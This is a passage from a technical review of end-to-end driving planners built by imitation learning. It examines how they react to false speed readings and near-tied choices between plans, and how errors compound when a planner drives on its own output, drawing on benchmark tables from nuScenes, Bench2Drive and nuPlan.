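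Both teams tested their planners with false speeds, in open loop on nuScenes and in closed loop in the Bench2Drive simulator. CausalVAD is built on VAD-tiny, a smaller version of VAD.

| Planner and measure | Correct speed | Halved | Raised by half | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, average error | 0.61 m | 3.05 m | 3.22 m | 5.54 m |
| AdaptiveAD, average error | 0.47 m | 2.41 m | 2.74 m | 4.08 m |
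| VAD-tiny, average error | 0.74 m | 3.80 m | 4.08 m | 6.94 m |
| CausalVAD, average error | 0.54 m | 2.84 m | 3.26 m | 4.80 m |
| VAD, driving score | 44.4 | 41.2 | 22.8 | 14.6 |
| AdaptiveAD, driving score | 49.5 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| VAD-tiny, driving score | 42.7 | 39.2 | 21.0 | 12.1 |
| CausalVAD, driving score | 49.8 | 45.1 | 28.1 | 18.1 |

How much the redesigns appear to help depends on whether the increase in error is measured in percentages or metres. Tang and colleagues stress that VAD's error rises by over 800% when its speed input is falsely set to zero, but AdaptiveAD's rises by about 770%. Percentages are a poor guide here because AdaptiveAD starts from a smaller error. In metres, which matter more on a road, the false zero adds 4.9 m to VAD's error and 3.6 m to AdaptiveAD's, about a quarter less. CausalVAD's increase is about 30% smaller than VAD-tiny's.

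Most of this advantage disappears in closed loop. Setting the speed input to zero lowers the score of every planner in the table by 29 to 32 points. Halving the speed lowers AdaptiveAD's score by 3.7 points and VAD's by 3.1, and CausalVAD also loses slightly more than the planner it was built from. But AdaptiveAD loses two points less than VAD when the speed is raised by half. The redesigned planners score higher under every falsified speed mainly because they also score higher with the correct one. They are better planners, but this is weak evidence that they depend less on the speed input while driving.

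VAD's average open-loop error is about the same whether its speed input is halved or raised by half, but in closed loop halving it lowers VAD's score by 3 points and raising it lowers the score by 22. A single measure of robustness to speed errors would hide this difference. A plausible reason for it is that a planner whose speed input is too low plans shorter trajectories and drives too slowly, which is usually safe, while one whose input is too high drives too fast.

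In the CausalVAD comparison, Tang, Zhou and colleagues describe VAD-tiny as having no ego-state inputs, but its error rises to 6.94 m when they set the speed to zero. They probably mean that the planning stage has no such inputs, while the speed still enters through the bird's-eye view. Li and colleagues had already warned that researchers often overlook this route.

### What the speed tests leave open

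All these errors are far larger than the flicker in the traffic queue. In the closed-loop tests they also last for the whole drive, whereas odometry noise changes from one reading to the next. Tang, Zhou and colleagues say such extreme conditions are rare in ordinary driving, and use them as a stress test of whether the planner checks its speed input against the camera images.

A planner told that it is stationary should change its plan, so a large change is not in itself a fault. In the test by Li and colleagues, VAD planned to stay put and was about 8.5 m off after 3 seconds, while AdaptiveAD was 5.4 m off. If the test drives were comparable, AdaptiveAD was still planning to move, so the images or other inputs must have partly offset the false reading. The tests show that these planners fail to detect most of the contradiction between the false reading and their other inputs, but not that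 they respond to speed more strongly than they should.

Comparing blank images with a false speed is also not entirely fair. Blank images remove information, and the planner can fall back on its other inputs, whereas a false speed of zero looks just like a correct reading from a stationary car. It would be fairer to compare a false speed with false images, such as images from another street, or blank images with a speed that the planner can recognise as missing. VAD probably does rely more on its speed input than on its cameras, given how well a network with only the ego state and the command does on the same data, but the ratio between errors of 6.16 m and 0.46 m does not measure how much more.

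### The dispute over the root cause

Li and colleagues attribute much of planners' reliance on the ego state to the nuScenes data, 73.9% of which is straight driving. A planner can fit most of that driving from the ego state. Tang and colleagues attribute the reliance mainly to the early mixing of the ego state into the scene features.

The data explanation is right that cars move steadily, but how straight they drive has little to do with it. Suppose the speeds in a dataset have a standard deviation of 5 m/s, and every car is always accelerating or braking at 1 m/s², a much greater rate of speed change than in nuScenes. In a tenth of a second the speed changes by 0.1 m/s, and the correlation between one speed reading and the next is still 0.9998. Cars are too heavy to change speed much in so short a time, whichever recordings are chosen. Adding more turns to the data would barely change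 this correlation, because a car's speed is just as persistent on a bend. The choice of recordings matters more over longer periods. Over 3 seconds, the same constant acceleration or braking lowers the correlation to 0.82, so using the scene helps the network more in the later part of a plan, provided the data contain enough changes of speed.

The best evidence for the architectural explanation comes from Li and colleagues, who removed the ego state from one stage of VAD at a time. The average error is 0.37 m with the ego state in both the bird's-eye view and planning stages. It rises to 0.72 m when the ego state is removed from the planning stage, and to 1.25 m when it is removed from both. The component that builds the bird's-eye view detects objects almost equally well with and without the ego state, so the early input does little for perception but improves the plan a great deal. This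 proves that VAD's planning uses the ego state that enters through the bird's-eye view stage. It doesn't show whether VAD relies on that input too much, because knowing the car's speed should improve a plan.

We can't tell from AdaptiveAD's results how much of its improvement in the falsified-speed tests came from separating the ego state from the scene, because Tang and colleagues report those tests only for the finished planner. When they added its components one by one, splitting the network into two branches slightly raised the average error, from 0.57 m to 0.62 m, but lowered the collision rate. Further components then reduced the error to 0.47 m.

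Evidence also suggests that the problem can arise without early mixing. PlanTF has no camera stage into which the ego state could leak. It encodes the car, the traffic and the map separately before combining them, yet it still drove far worse when its inputs included past motion. The regression has only two weights, and it too relies on past motion, putting 0.92 on the previous action. A design can still change how clearly the scene reaches the planner, and the regression suggests that this matters a lot. Cutting the scene noise from 0.25 to 0.01 moved most of the weight to the scene with no change in the driving.

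A third position rejects the causal diagnosis. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that the network in the de Haan group's experiments could observe everything relevant, so nothing hidden was distorting the link between inputs and actions. Behaviour cloning would then learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent what the expert does. They attribute the failures to limited data or a limited network. The network relies on inputs that predict the human's action very well but become misleading once its own mistakes affect them, so a car that brakes by mistake keeps braking. When they tried plain behaviour cloning on several standard benchmarks, it worked very well, contrary to earlier reports.

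In the regression, this argument holds only if the scene cue has no noise. Least squares would then put a weight of 1 on the scene and 0 on the previous action, and enough data would cure the problem. With noise, the planner cannot see part of what the human reacted to, and even unlimited data of the same kind would not change the weights. Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden causes would have this effect. Real planners are surely closer to the noisy case, since no camera or tracker captures everything a driver notices. Feedback also cannot fully explain the errors that follow a wrong speed reading. If the odometry of a stationary car reports 0.2 m/s, the planner's first wrong plan comes before any of its own mistakes have fed back.

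Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, review this continuing disagreement from a robotics perspective and conclude that, under either name, the problem remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They also prove that no amount of data helps in one setting, where a small network learns to correct a larger robot policy by imitating the difference between a human operator's action and the policy's own. If the small network receives the policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and must then learn the operator's entire behaviour from a handful of examples. They therefore withhold that input.

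The proof does not apply directly to driving, where speed is not part of the answer in exactly the same way. The remedy is also hard to transfer. The small robot network can do without the policy's action because the larger policy still supplies it, but a planner that is not given the car's speed lacks information it needs to start a plan smoothly.

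## Why nearly identical inputs can produce different plans

Reliance on the car's own motion does not explain plans that shift by much more than the 8-metre yardstick. A small input change can shift the plan this much when the readings are inconsistent with each other in a way they never are under a human driver, or when the planner rates two quite different plans almost equally.

### Readings that contradict each other

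In recorded human driving, the car's speed matches the spacing of its past positions, its acceleration matches the change in speed, and its steering angle matches the curve of its path. Nearly all the readings in the training data are therefore consistent with each other. If only the speed reading is wrong, the planner receives a combination of inputs that is rare in its training data.

Suppose a planner receives the car's speed twice, once as an odometry reading $v$ and once as a value $u$ calculated from past positions. It puts the end of its 8-second plan at a distance of $w_v v+w_u u$. In the recordings $v$ and $u$ are equal, so any two weights that add up to 8 give the same training loss. If $v$ is then wrong by 0.2 m/s while $u$ is right, the end of the plan moves by 1.6 m with weights $w_v=8$ and $w_u=0$, by 0.8 m with 4 and 4, and by 4 m with 20 and −12.

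This freedom does not always make a planner oversensitive. For a rule this simple, ordinary training that starts with both weights at zero ends with both at 4, and the resulting rule reacts less than the yardstick. Training a large network is not guaranteed to produce a planner with such low sensitivity.

The data can also reward a steep response, because a small difference between two speed readings reveals the car's acceleration. Let $v'$ be the speed $\tau$ seconds ago. If the car keeps accelerating at the same rate, then after $T$ seconds it has covered

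$$p_T=vT+\frac{T^2}{2\tau}\,(v-v')$$

With $T=8$ and readings half a second apart, this is $8v+64(v-v')$. An offset of 0.2 m/s in both readings moves the end of the plan by 1.6 m, the same as the baseline. The same error in only the newest reading moves it by 14.4 m, nine times as far, because the rule treats the error as acceleration. Readings 2 seconds apart would reduce this to 4.8 m. An error of 0.1 m/s² in a separate acceleration input has a similar effect, adding 3.2 m over 8 seconds.

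A trained planner would probably react less than this. Drivers rarely hold one acceleration for 8 seconds, so training would reduce the weight on the difference. It would reduce that weight further if the recordings contained the same noise as the car's sensors. Smoothed recordings lack that noise, so a planner trained on them doesn't learn to discount sudden small changes in speed.

PlanTF provides some indirect evidence that unfamiliar inputs matter. Its inputs use coordinates centred on the car. Cheng and colleagues got the 14-point gain from shifting the car during training only when they re-centred the coordinates on its new position. Without re-centring, the car appeared off-centre, which never happens when the planner drives, and the same shifts raised the score by only 2.4 points.

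### PlanTF's gradients and steering test

The gradients that Cheng and colleagues computed for a left turn measure how sharply PlanTF's plan changes with each input at a single moment. Their units differ (per radian for steering, per m/s for speed), so we can't tell from their sizes alone which input matters most. To compare them, we first have to multiply each gradient by a realistic error in that input, perhaps 0.01 radians for steering.

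In the same scene, changing the steering input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians sent the plan off the road, but that is a very large change. A car with a 3 m wheelbase steered at 0.15 radians drives in a circle of 20 m radius. At 0.5 radians the radius is 5.5 m, about as tight as most cars can turn. A car that held that angle would probably leave the road too. The test therefore shows that PlanTF did not correct an implausible steering reading even though it had the map, but it does not show that PlanTF reacted more strongly than simple extrapolation would.

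The same geometry gives a baseline for small steering errors, like the one for speed. A steering error of 0.01 radians, held over 20 m, moves the car about 0.7 m sideways. A planner would be oversensitive to steering noise if its plan moved much more than that. The gradient is the right way to measure sensitivity to errors this small, but it describes only one moment in one scene.

### A near tie between two plans

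Suppose a van has broken down in the middle lane of a three-lane road with lanes 3.5 m wide, and the car behind it can pass on either side. Let $x$ be how far the van appears to the left of the lane's centre, in metres. The planner scores passing on the left as $1-2x$ and passing on the right as $1+2x$, so the side with more room scores higher.

One kind of planner picks the plan with the higher score. Another turns the scores into probabilities, using

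$$P(\text{left})=\frac{e^{1-2x}}{e^{1-2x}+e^{1+2x}}$$

and outputs the average of the two plans, weighted by these probabilities. The table shows where each plan ends when the van appears slightly to one side of the centre or the other.

| Where the van appears | Score for left | Score for right | Picks the higher score | Takes the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm right of centre | 1.04 | 0.96 | 3.5 m left | 0.14 m left |
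| 2 cm left of centre | 0.96 | 1.04 | 3.5 m right | 0.14 m right |

A 4 cm change in the van's measured position moves the first planner's endpoint by 7 m, although each score changes by only 0.08. The second planner's endpoint moves by 28 cm, but both of its plans drive straight into the van. In the queue, the competing plans would be staying put and moving off.

Averaging smooths the response only while the scores don't strongly favor one plan. If the scores were 25 times as sensitive to the van's position, the same 4 cm would move the average from 2.7 m left to 2.7 m right, nearly as abrupt a change as when the planner picks one plan. A single-output planner can therefore also respond abruptly if a small change in the input sharply changes which future the human drivers chose.

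Away from the tie, the planner that picks doesn't react to small errors. If the van is half a metre to the left of the centre, another 4 cm makes no difference. How often noise changes the plan depends on how close the scene is to a tie. Suppose random errors in the measured position have a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the planner makes ten plans a second. If the van is exactly in the centre, the plan changes sides about five times a second. If it is 5 cm off-centre, a reading falls on the wrong side only about once every 16 seconds. A sensitivity test on randomly chosen scenes could easily miss the few that are close enough to a tie for noise to change the plan.

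### Slowing down as an average

Jaeger and colleagues found a clear case of averaging in the CARLA simulator in 2023. Their training data came from a program that always aimed for one of four speeds: 29 km/h normally, 18 km/h at junctions, 7 km/h near pedestrians, or 0. TransFuser, a planner that uses a camera and lidar, learned from this program but produced speeds all the way from 0 to 29 km/h. In one example, it approached a green light at about 20 km/h. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about whether the light would turn red.

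To test whether averaging helped, the researchers changed the network to plan the path separately and give a probability for each of the four speeds. Averaging was safer in this test. The car hit other vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre when it drove at the most likely speed, and 0.83 times when it drove at the average speed, weighted by the probabilities. The original TransFuser, which averaged without being designed to, had 0.70 collisions per kilometre.

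The average also changes more smoothly than the most likely speed. If the probability of 29 km/h falls from 51% to 49% and the probability of 18 km/h rises from 49% to 51%, the most likely speed drops from 29 to 18 km/h, while the average drops only from 23.6 to 23.4 km/h.

Averaging two reasonable paths may produce an unsafe one, even though averaging two reasonable speeds is often safe. *DRIFT* (2026) introduces a planner that generates 48 candidate plans and uses a trained network to combine them, taking the scene into account. Replacing that network with a plain average lowers the planner's NAVSIM score from 89.6 to 85.1. The loss is moderate, probably because in most scenes the candidates do not conflict.

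Jaeger and colleagues also point out a problem with steering when the car is stopped. All the planned positions then fall on one point, so the direction from one to the next is undefined. If two planned positions are 2 cm apart and one shifts sideways by 1 cm, the direction changes by 27 degrees. Nearly identical planned positions can therefore produce very different steering, unless the controller has a special rule for standing still.

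### Plans that change from frame to frame

A planner that chooses afresh at each step can keep switching between plans that score almost equally. *SanD-Planner* (2026) gives an example from robot navigation, in which a robot had to go around a roughly symmetrical obstacle that it could see only in part. A version of the planner without information about the previous plan generated several routes at each step and chose the one with the best score. Its choice alternated between the two sides of the obstacle until the robot collided.

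More varied candidates can make such changes more frequent. The planner in *Drive-JEPA* (2026) learns from several good trajectories per scene instead of only the human's. This makes its candidates more diverse, but it can also make successive plans differ more and the ride less comfortable.

Planners that generate their candidate plans from random noise can produce different plans even from identical inputs. *DRIFT* is one of these planners. Its NAVSIM score stayed between 89.48 and 89.64 across ten runs with different random noise, so the noise hardly affects its average quality. Individual plans may still have differed, since passing an obstacle on the left can earn the same score as passing it on the right.

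*Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) introduces a metric for how well successive plans agree. It assumes that planners working only from the current frame are vulnerable when something briefly blocks the view. Most roads in nuScenes are straight and reveal little inconsistency, so the paper also adds a test set of turns. The planner in *MomADv2* (2026) has a 6.6% lower error on this metric than the planner introduced in *Don't Shake the Wheel*. But a planner that never changed its plan would score perfectly on such a metric, so a good score does not show that the plans were right.

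The problem can also appear on straight roads. *Diffusion Forcing Planner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a new planner with Diffusion Planner, which it builds on, in nuPlan's closed-loop test. Both generate plans by gradually removing noise from a random starting trajectory, but the new one also uses the car's past trajectory as adjustable guidance. The table shows the share of scenes in which each planner met nuPlan's comfort limits.

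| Scene type | Diffusion Planner | Diffusion Forcing Planner | PlanTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 94% | 96% | 89% |
| High speed | 61% | 97% | 95% |
| Starting a left turn | 90% | 94% | 81% |
| Starting a right turn | 95% | 96% | 92% |

Diffusion Planner's ride was least comfortable at high speed, where the right plan should change least. In one nearly straight scene at constant speed, its plans visibly fluctuated from frame to frame, while the new planner's stayed steady. Over all frames, the new planner's average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was 18.9% lower.

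The driving data alone is unlikely to explain these results, because all three planners learned from nuPlan but only Diffusion Planner had this problem at high speed. The way it generates plans is a more likely cause, and some of the variation may come from its random starting noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute the instability to small perturbations that build up across frames, but they did not add perturbations of a known size. The car was also following the planner's own plans, so the comfort results do not show how much a small input change altered the plan at any one instant.

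### Planning with realistic input errors

*FlowAD* compares its planner with SparseDrive, the camera-based planner it builds on, when camera and ego-pose parameters are off by up to 5%. Both planners run in open loop on nuScenes.

| Planner and measure | Correct parameters | Parameters off by up to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, average error | 0.58 m | 0.65 m |
| SparseDrive, collision rate | 0.06% | 0.08% |
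| SparseDrive, response delay | 2.30 frames | 3.22 frames |
| FlowAD, average error | 0.52 m | 0.56 m |
| FlowAD, collision rate | 0.05% | 0.06% |

The response delay is the number of frames from a new driving command until the planned position 3 seconds ahead is within half a metre of the human driver's. SparseDrive's average error rose by 12%, but its delay rose by 40%. If many plans are already close to the half-metre limit, a small change in the plans can have a large effect on the delay, so the longer delay does not mean that the plans themselves changed sharply.

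These averages do not suggest that SparseDrive generally overreacts to errors of a few per cent. But the test changes the cameras and the pose together, so it does not isolate the effect of a wrong pose. SparseDrive also detected objects less accurately with the altered parameters, which may partly explain why its plans got worse.

In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) tested errors in detecting other road users. They trained a network to imitate the mistakes of three camera-based object detectors, including missed objects, false detections and wrong positions or speeds. They then fed the imitated detections to a typical imitation planner that plans 3 seconds ahead, along with a map, a driving command and the car's correct speed. They trained a separate version of the planner on each detector's output.

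For each scene, the researchers searched the plausible errors for ones that would make the planned trajectory hit something. The error network's internal variables determine the pattern of mistakes, and the search could move each variable up to one, two or three standard deviations from its mean. The table shows the share of scenes in which the plan led to a collision.

| Detector | Its real output | Most likely imitated errors | Worst found, 1 SD | Worst found, 2 SD | Worst found, 3 SD |
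|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The first two columns both include ordinary detection errors, so the small difference between them shows that the imitated detections affect the planner much as the real ones do. It does not show that these errors are harmless, because the table has no column for perfect detections.

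The search raised the collision rate by up to 85%, from 3.36% to 6.20%, an increase of about one scene in 35. In more than nine-tenths of the scenes, it found no plausible error that caused a collision. We would expect this if the planner's response to small errors is harmless in most scenes and dangerously sharp in a few, although some plans may also have changed a lot without causing a collision.

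The errors in successful attacks were similar in size to the real detector's errors, or smaller. Each planner had also learned from its detector's imperfect output, so unfamiliar inputs are a less likely explanation here, although the search may have found unusual combinations of familiar errors.

But Hanselmann and colleagues chose these errors because they did damage, so the results do not show how often such errors would occur by chance. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added random errors of a realistic size to the detected road users in nuPlan, one planner's score fell by only three points. A planner can cope well with random errors and still react badly to a particular error of the same size.

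The errors in the *EMPERROR* test were mostly in the planned speed, and included sudden braking and acceleration in stationary traffic. The car's own speed reading was correct throughout, so a planner can make these errors without any error in the ego state.

### Noise in lane-change prediction

*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) tests how noise affects a model that predicts whether vehicles on a highway will keep their lane, move left or move right. The model doesn't drive a car, so its results are not evidence about planning performance. But it has to choose between different futures from noisy measurements, and the test includes very small errors.

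They added random noise to speeds, accelerations, displacements, and the gaps and relative speeds between vehicles. The standard deviation of the noise was the same number whether the unit was metres, m/s or m/s², so a value of 0.5 is a small error in a 20 m gap but a large one in the acceleration of a car in steady traffic. The table shows the overall accuracy and the F1 score for each manoeuvre, which combines the share of actual cases the model finds with the share of its predictions that are right.

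| Noise level | Accuracy | Lane keeping | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 93.5 | 89.7 | 87.2 |
| 0.05 | 88.6% | 92.3 | 88.1 | 85.3 |
| 0.10 | 86.5% | 91.1 | 85.8 | 82.7 |
| 0.20 | 82.6% | 88.5 | 81.2 | 78.1 |
| 0.50 | 68.0% | 76.3 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

Each prediction can only switch abruptly from one manoeuvre to another, but accuracy falls gradually because the predictions for different vehicles switch at different noise levels. The same may be true of planners. In *Lost in Fog*, a driving model's performance worsened almost in proportion to the noise in its camera images, but this was an average over nearly 2,000 scenes, and the plan could still have jumped in some of them.

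Lane keeping held up best at every noise level. Asamoah and colleagues explain that noise easily hides the subtle sideways movements that signal a lane change. Lane keeping may also benefit from being common, since a model predicts the most frequent answer when the evidence is weak. Either way, the manoeuvre closest to driving straight ahead was the least sensitive to noise, although the popular explanation of overreacting planners would lead us to expect problems there. But the recordings come from highways, and deciding whether to keep a lane is different from deciding whether to move off in a queue.

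## How driving on its own output enlarges a planner's errors

A planner's wrong plan affects its next input, because the car follows the plan and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up. If the plan steers 10 cm too far left, the car is soon in a position that the human driver never occupied at that point. The recordings may contain few examples of what to do there, so the next plan is more likely to be wrong too. A lane-change model's errors don't build up this way, because its predictions have no effect on the next recording it receives.

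Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the planner encounters when it drives. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this covariate shift, a statistical term, and attributes it partly to recordings that cover too few situations. Driving in an unfamiliar city can also cause distribution shift, even if the planner has made no errors.

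### Ross and Bagnell's bound, and DAgger

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that a planner picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as the car is in situations typical of human driving. In the worst case, its first mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, and every later action is wrong as well. A mistake at the first of $T$ steps then spoils $T$ steps, a mistake at the second spoils $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most about

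$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(T+(T-1)+\dots+1\bigr)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2$$

The published bound is the slightly looser $\varepsilon T^2$. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the expected number of wrong steps would be only $\varepsilon T$. A nuPlan run has about 150 steps, so an error rate of one in a thousand would give 0.15 wrong steps without feedback and, under the tighter bound, up to about 11 with it.

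The bound assumes that each action is either right or wrong, and that the penalty for any step is at most 1. Its $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the human's driving, which is what an open-loop test measures. The bound is a worst case, and many planners do recover from small mistakes, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some problems are this bad. In one, a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but later has to use its own previous output instead. With the same error rate and 150 steps, it makes about 10 mistakes on average.

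Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It trains a planner on the expert's driving and lets that planner drive. The expert then gives the right action for each situation the planner got into. DAgger adds these examples to the data, trains a new planner on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. The data therefore include situations that result from the planner's own mistakes and the right responses to them.

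With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. The $\varepsilon$ now covers the situations that successive planners got into, which may be harder to learn than ordinary human driving. The proof also requires a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks generally do not have.

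Ross and Bagnell's group tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, where a simple controller steered from a tiny image five times a second. When they trained it only on a human's laps, adding more laps didn't reduce how often the kart fell off the track. The laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover. A different mix of equally clean laps probably wouldn't have helped either. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the kart never fell off.

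In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the controller trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. A planner that stays stopped in a traffic queue has a different problem, since human recordings include many stopped cars.

### How one error carries over into the next

Steering and speed errors come in all sizes, so a simple recursion describes them better than a count of wrong actions. Let $e_t$ be the car's distance to one side of its proper path at step $t$, and $n_t$ a new disturbance such as a gust of wind:

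$$e_{t+1}=\lambda e_t+n_t$$

The number $\lambda$ combines the car's motion with the planner's response. At $\lambda=0.9$, each step removes a tenth of the error. If the disturbances are independent and have a typical size of $\sigma$, the error settles at a typical size of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}}\approx 2.3\,\sigma$$

because pushes to the left and right partly cancel. A constant push $b$ never cancels, and the error builds up to $b/(1-\lambda)=10\,b$. Slowly varying disturbances fall in between. If each has a correlation of 0.82 with the one before, the error is about 5.9 times their typical size. Slow disturbances half as large as independent ones therefore do slightly more damage, $2.9\,\sigma$ against $2.3\,\sigma$.

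At $\lambda=1.05$, an error grows about 130-fold in 100 steps, or ten seconds at 10 Hz, so 1 cm becomes 1.3 m.

The planner's sensitivity helps determine $\lambda$. Suppose a car left alone would keep its sideways offset, and at each step the planner moves it back by $k$ times the offset. Then $\lambda=1-k$. A gentle correction of $k=0.1$ gives $\lambda=0.9$. A planner that extrapolates the car's drift and steers slightly further the same way might have $k=-0.05$, which gives $\lambda=1.05$. A correction in the right direction can also enlarge the offset if it is too strong. With $k=2.1$, $\lambda$ is $-1.1$, and the car swings from side to side, 10% further at each step.

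Wrong measurements enter the recursion differently from real pushes. If the measured offset is wrong by $m_t$, the planner responds to $e_t+m_t$, and the recursion becomes

$$e_{t+1}=(1-k)\,e_t-k\,m_t+n_t$$

With $k=0.1$, independent measurement noise causes an error only 0.23 times its size, and a constant measurement error of 10 cm puts the car 10 cm off its path. With $k=1.9$, the same independent noise causes an error 4.4 times its size. A gentle planner can therefore be slow to correct a real push yet barely react to noisy readings, so robustness to one doesn't imply robustness to the other.

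A real planner's $\lambda$ changes with speed, the road and the traffic. It may be below 1 on an open lane but briefly rise far above 1 when two plans are nearly tied.

### What changes when actions are continuous

The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound is useless for a planner that outputs exact positions if only an exact match with the expert counts as right, because $\varepsilon$ is then 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learned steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, however close it is.

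They also prove that the error can be much worse for some problems. If the learned policy is smooth, deterministic and based only on the current state, its error in operation can grow at least in proportion to $1.05^H$ over $H$ steps, until it reaches a ceiling. For 150 steps, that factor is about 1,500. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out, both without any control and with the expert in control.

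The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the controls, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the recordings which system it faces. Each expert's behaviour is safe in its own system but makes errors grow in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate neither expert. So errors grow in at least one system, whatever smooth policy the learner chooses.

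This is a constructed worst case, and it depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds. Engineers know fairly well how a car responds to steering and braking, so the result is less alarming for driving. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the system is unstable without control, they show that no method that learns only from expert recordings can rule out exponential growth in its errors.

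One of their positive results connects feedback directly to sensitivity. If the car and planner together form a stable system, the extra cost of driving is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)$$

times the planner's error on the expert's data. Here $\rho$ is the share of a disturbance that survives each step, $C$ is a constant, and $L$ is the planner's greatest sensitivity to its input. The guarantee therefore weakens as sensitivity rises. At $\rho=0.9$ the factor $1/(1-\rho)$ is 10, the same as for a constant push in the recursion.

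Action chunking means carrying out several planned actions before looking at the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that it prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without the planner. A low-level controller that tracks a target position can provide this stability.

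*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a different reason for the benefit. In its worst case, the error of a policy that reacts to the latest state grows as $2^H$ over $H$ steps, while chunks of $k$ actions reduce this to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For 20 steps and chunks of 10, this falls from about a million to 121. But a policy that acts on old information reduces the error exactly as much, so in this setting the growth comes from the policy reacting immediately to the results of its own errors. A planner in nuPlan reacts immediately because it makes a new plan at every step.

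Experiments suggest this mechanism has limits in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied how many actions a robot carried out before planning again. Growing errors strongly affected the best number of actions only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. Above 200 demonstrations, adding more made only a modest difference.

Some planners choose from a fixed list of actions or trajectories instead of outputting exact numbers. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the error from using a coarse list grows only polynomially if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition. A planner that switches between two plans after a tiny change in input may well fail that condition.

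### Adding noise to the controls

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) run the most direct driving test of growing errors. At every step of a nuPlan simulation, they add noise to the commands for acceleration and for how fast the steering angle changes. One kind of noise is independent from step to step. The other varies slowly, like a crosswind, and mostly fades over about half a second.

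At the highest level, the independent noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.3 radians per second for steering. In a tenth of a second, this typically changes the speed by 0.15 m/s, which is close to the flicker in the traffic queue, but here the car's speed really changes. Left uncorrected for a second, the steering noise would typically turn the wheels by about 5 degrees. The low level is a third as strong. The researchers use the same settings for the slow noise, but the way they generate it typically makes it only about half as large as the independent noise.

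They tested five planners. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learn by imitation, and PLUTO adds a rule-based refinement to an imitation planner. PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules, and CaRL learned by trial and error in a simulator. The table shows the planners' scores out of 100 on Val14, averaged over three runs, with other traffic replaying its recorded motion.

| Planner | No noise | Independent, low | Independent, medium | Independent, high | Slow, low | Slow, medium | Slow, high |
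|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 83.0 | 68.8 | 52.0 | 79.3 | 54.5 | 42.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 63.4 | 84.3 | 68.0 | 52.9 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 67.9 | 87.8 | 72.1 | 63.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 76.5 | 88.5 | 80.1 | 70.5 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 88.4 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 87.1 |

Low independent noise lowers every planner's score by less than 3 points. At the highest noise level, PlanTF loses 32 points and Diffusion Planner loses 26, although both were trained to recover from shifted positions. CaRL loses less than 6, so a planner can still keep most of its score at this level. When the other traffic reacts to the car, the five planners rank in the same order under both kinds of noise at the highest level.

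Slow noise lowers the imitation planners' scores more even though it is smaller, as the recursion predicts for disturbances that push the same way for several steps. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed centred. How much more slow noise harms Diffusion Planner is uncertain, because its scores at the highest noise level had a standard deviation of 7.5 points between runs. PlanTF's scores vary less, so its further loss of 9 points under slow noise is more reliable. CaRL's scores under the two kinds of noise are too close to tell apart.

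PDM-Closed learned nothing from human trajectories, yet it loses 16 points with independent noise and 22 with slow noise, so imitation cannot be the whole explanation. PlanTF loses about twice as much in both cases.

CaRL's advantage is also hard to interpret. Canevaro and colleagues favour the explanation that trial and error gave it practice in recovering from its own mistakes. But its training rewarded progress, safety and comfort, which are large parts of the nuPlan score, while the imitation planners learned to match human trajectories. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet separate the effect of the reward from that of closed-loop training.

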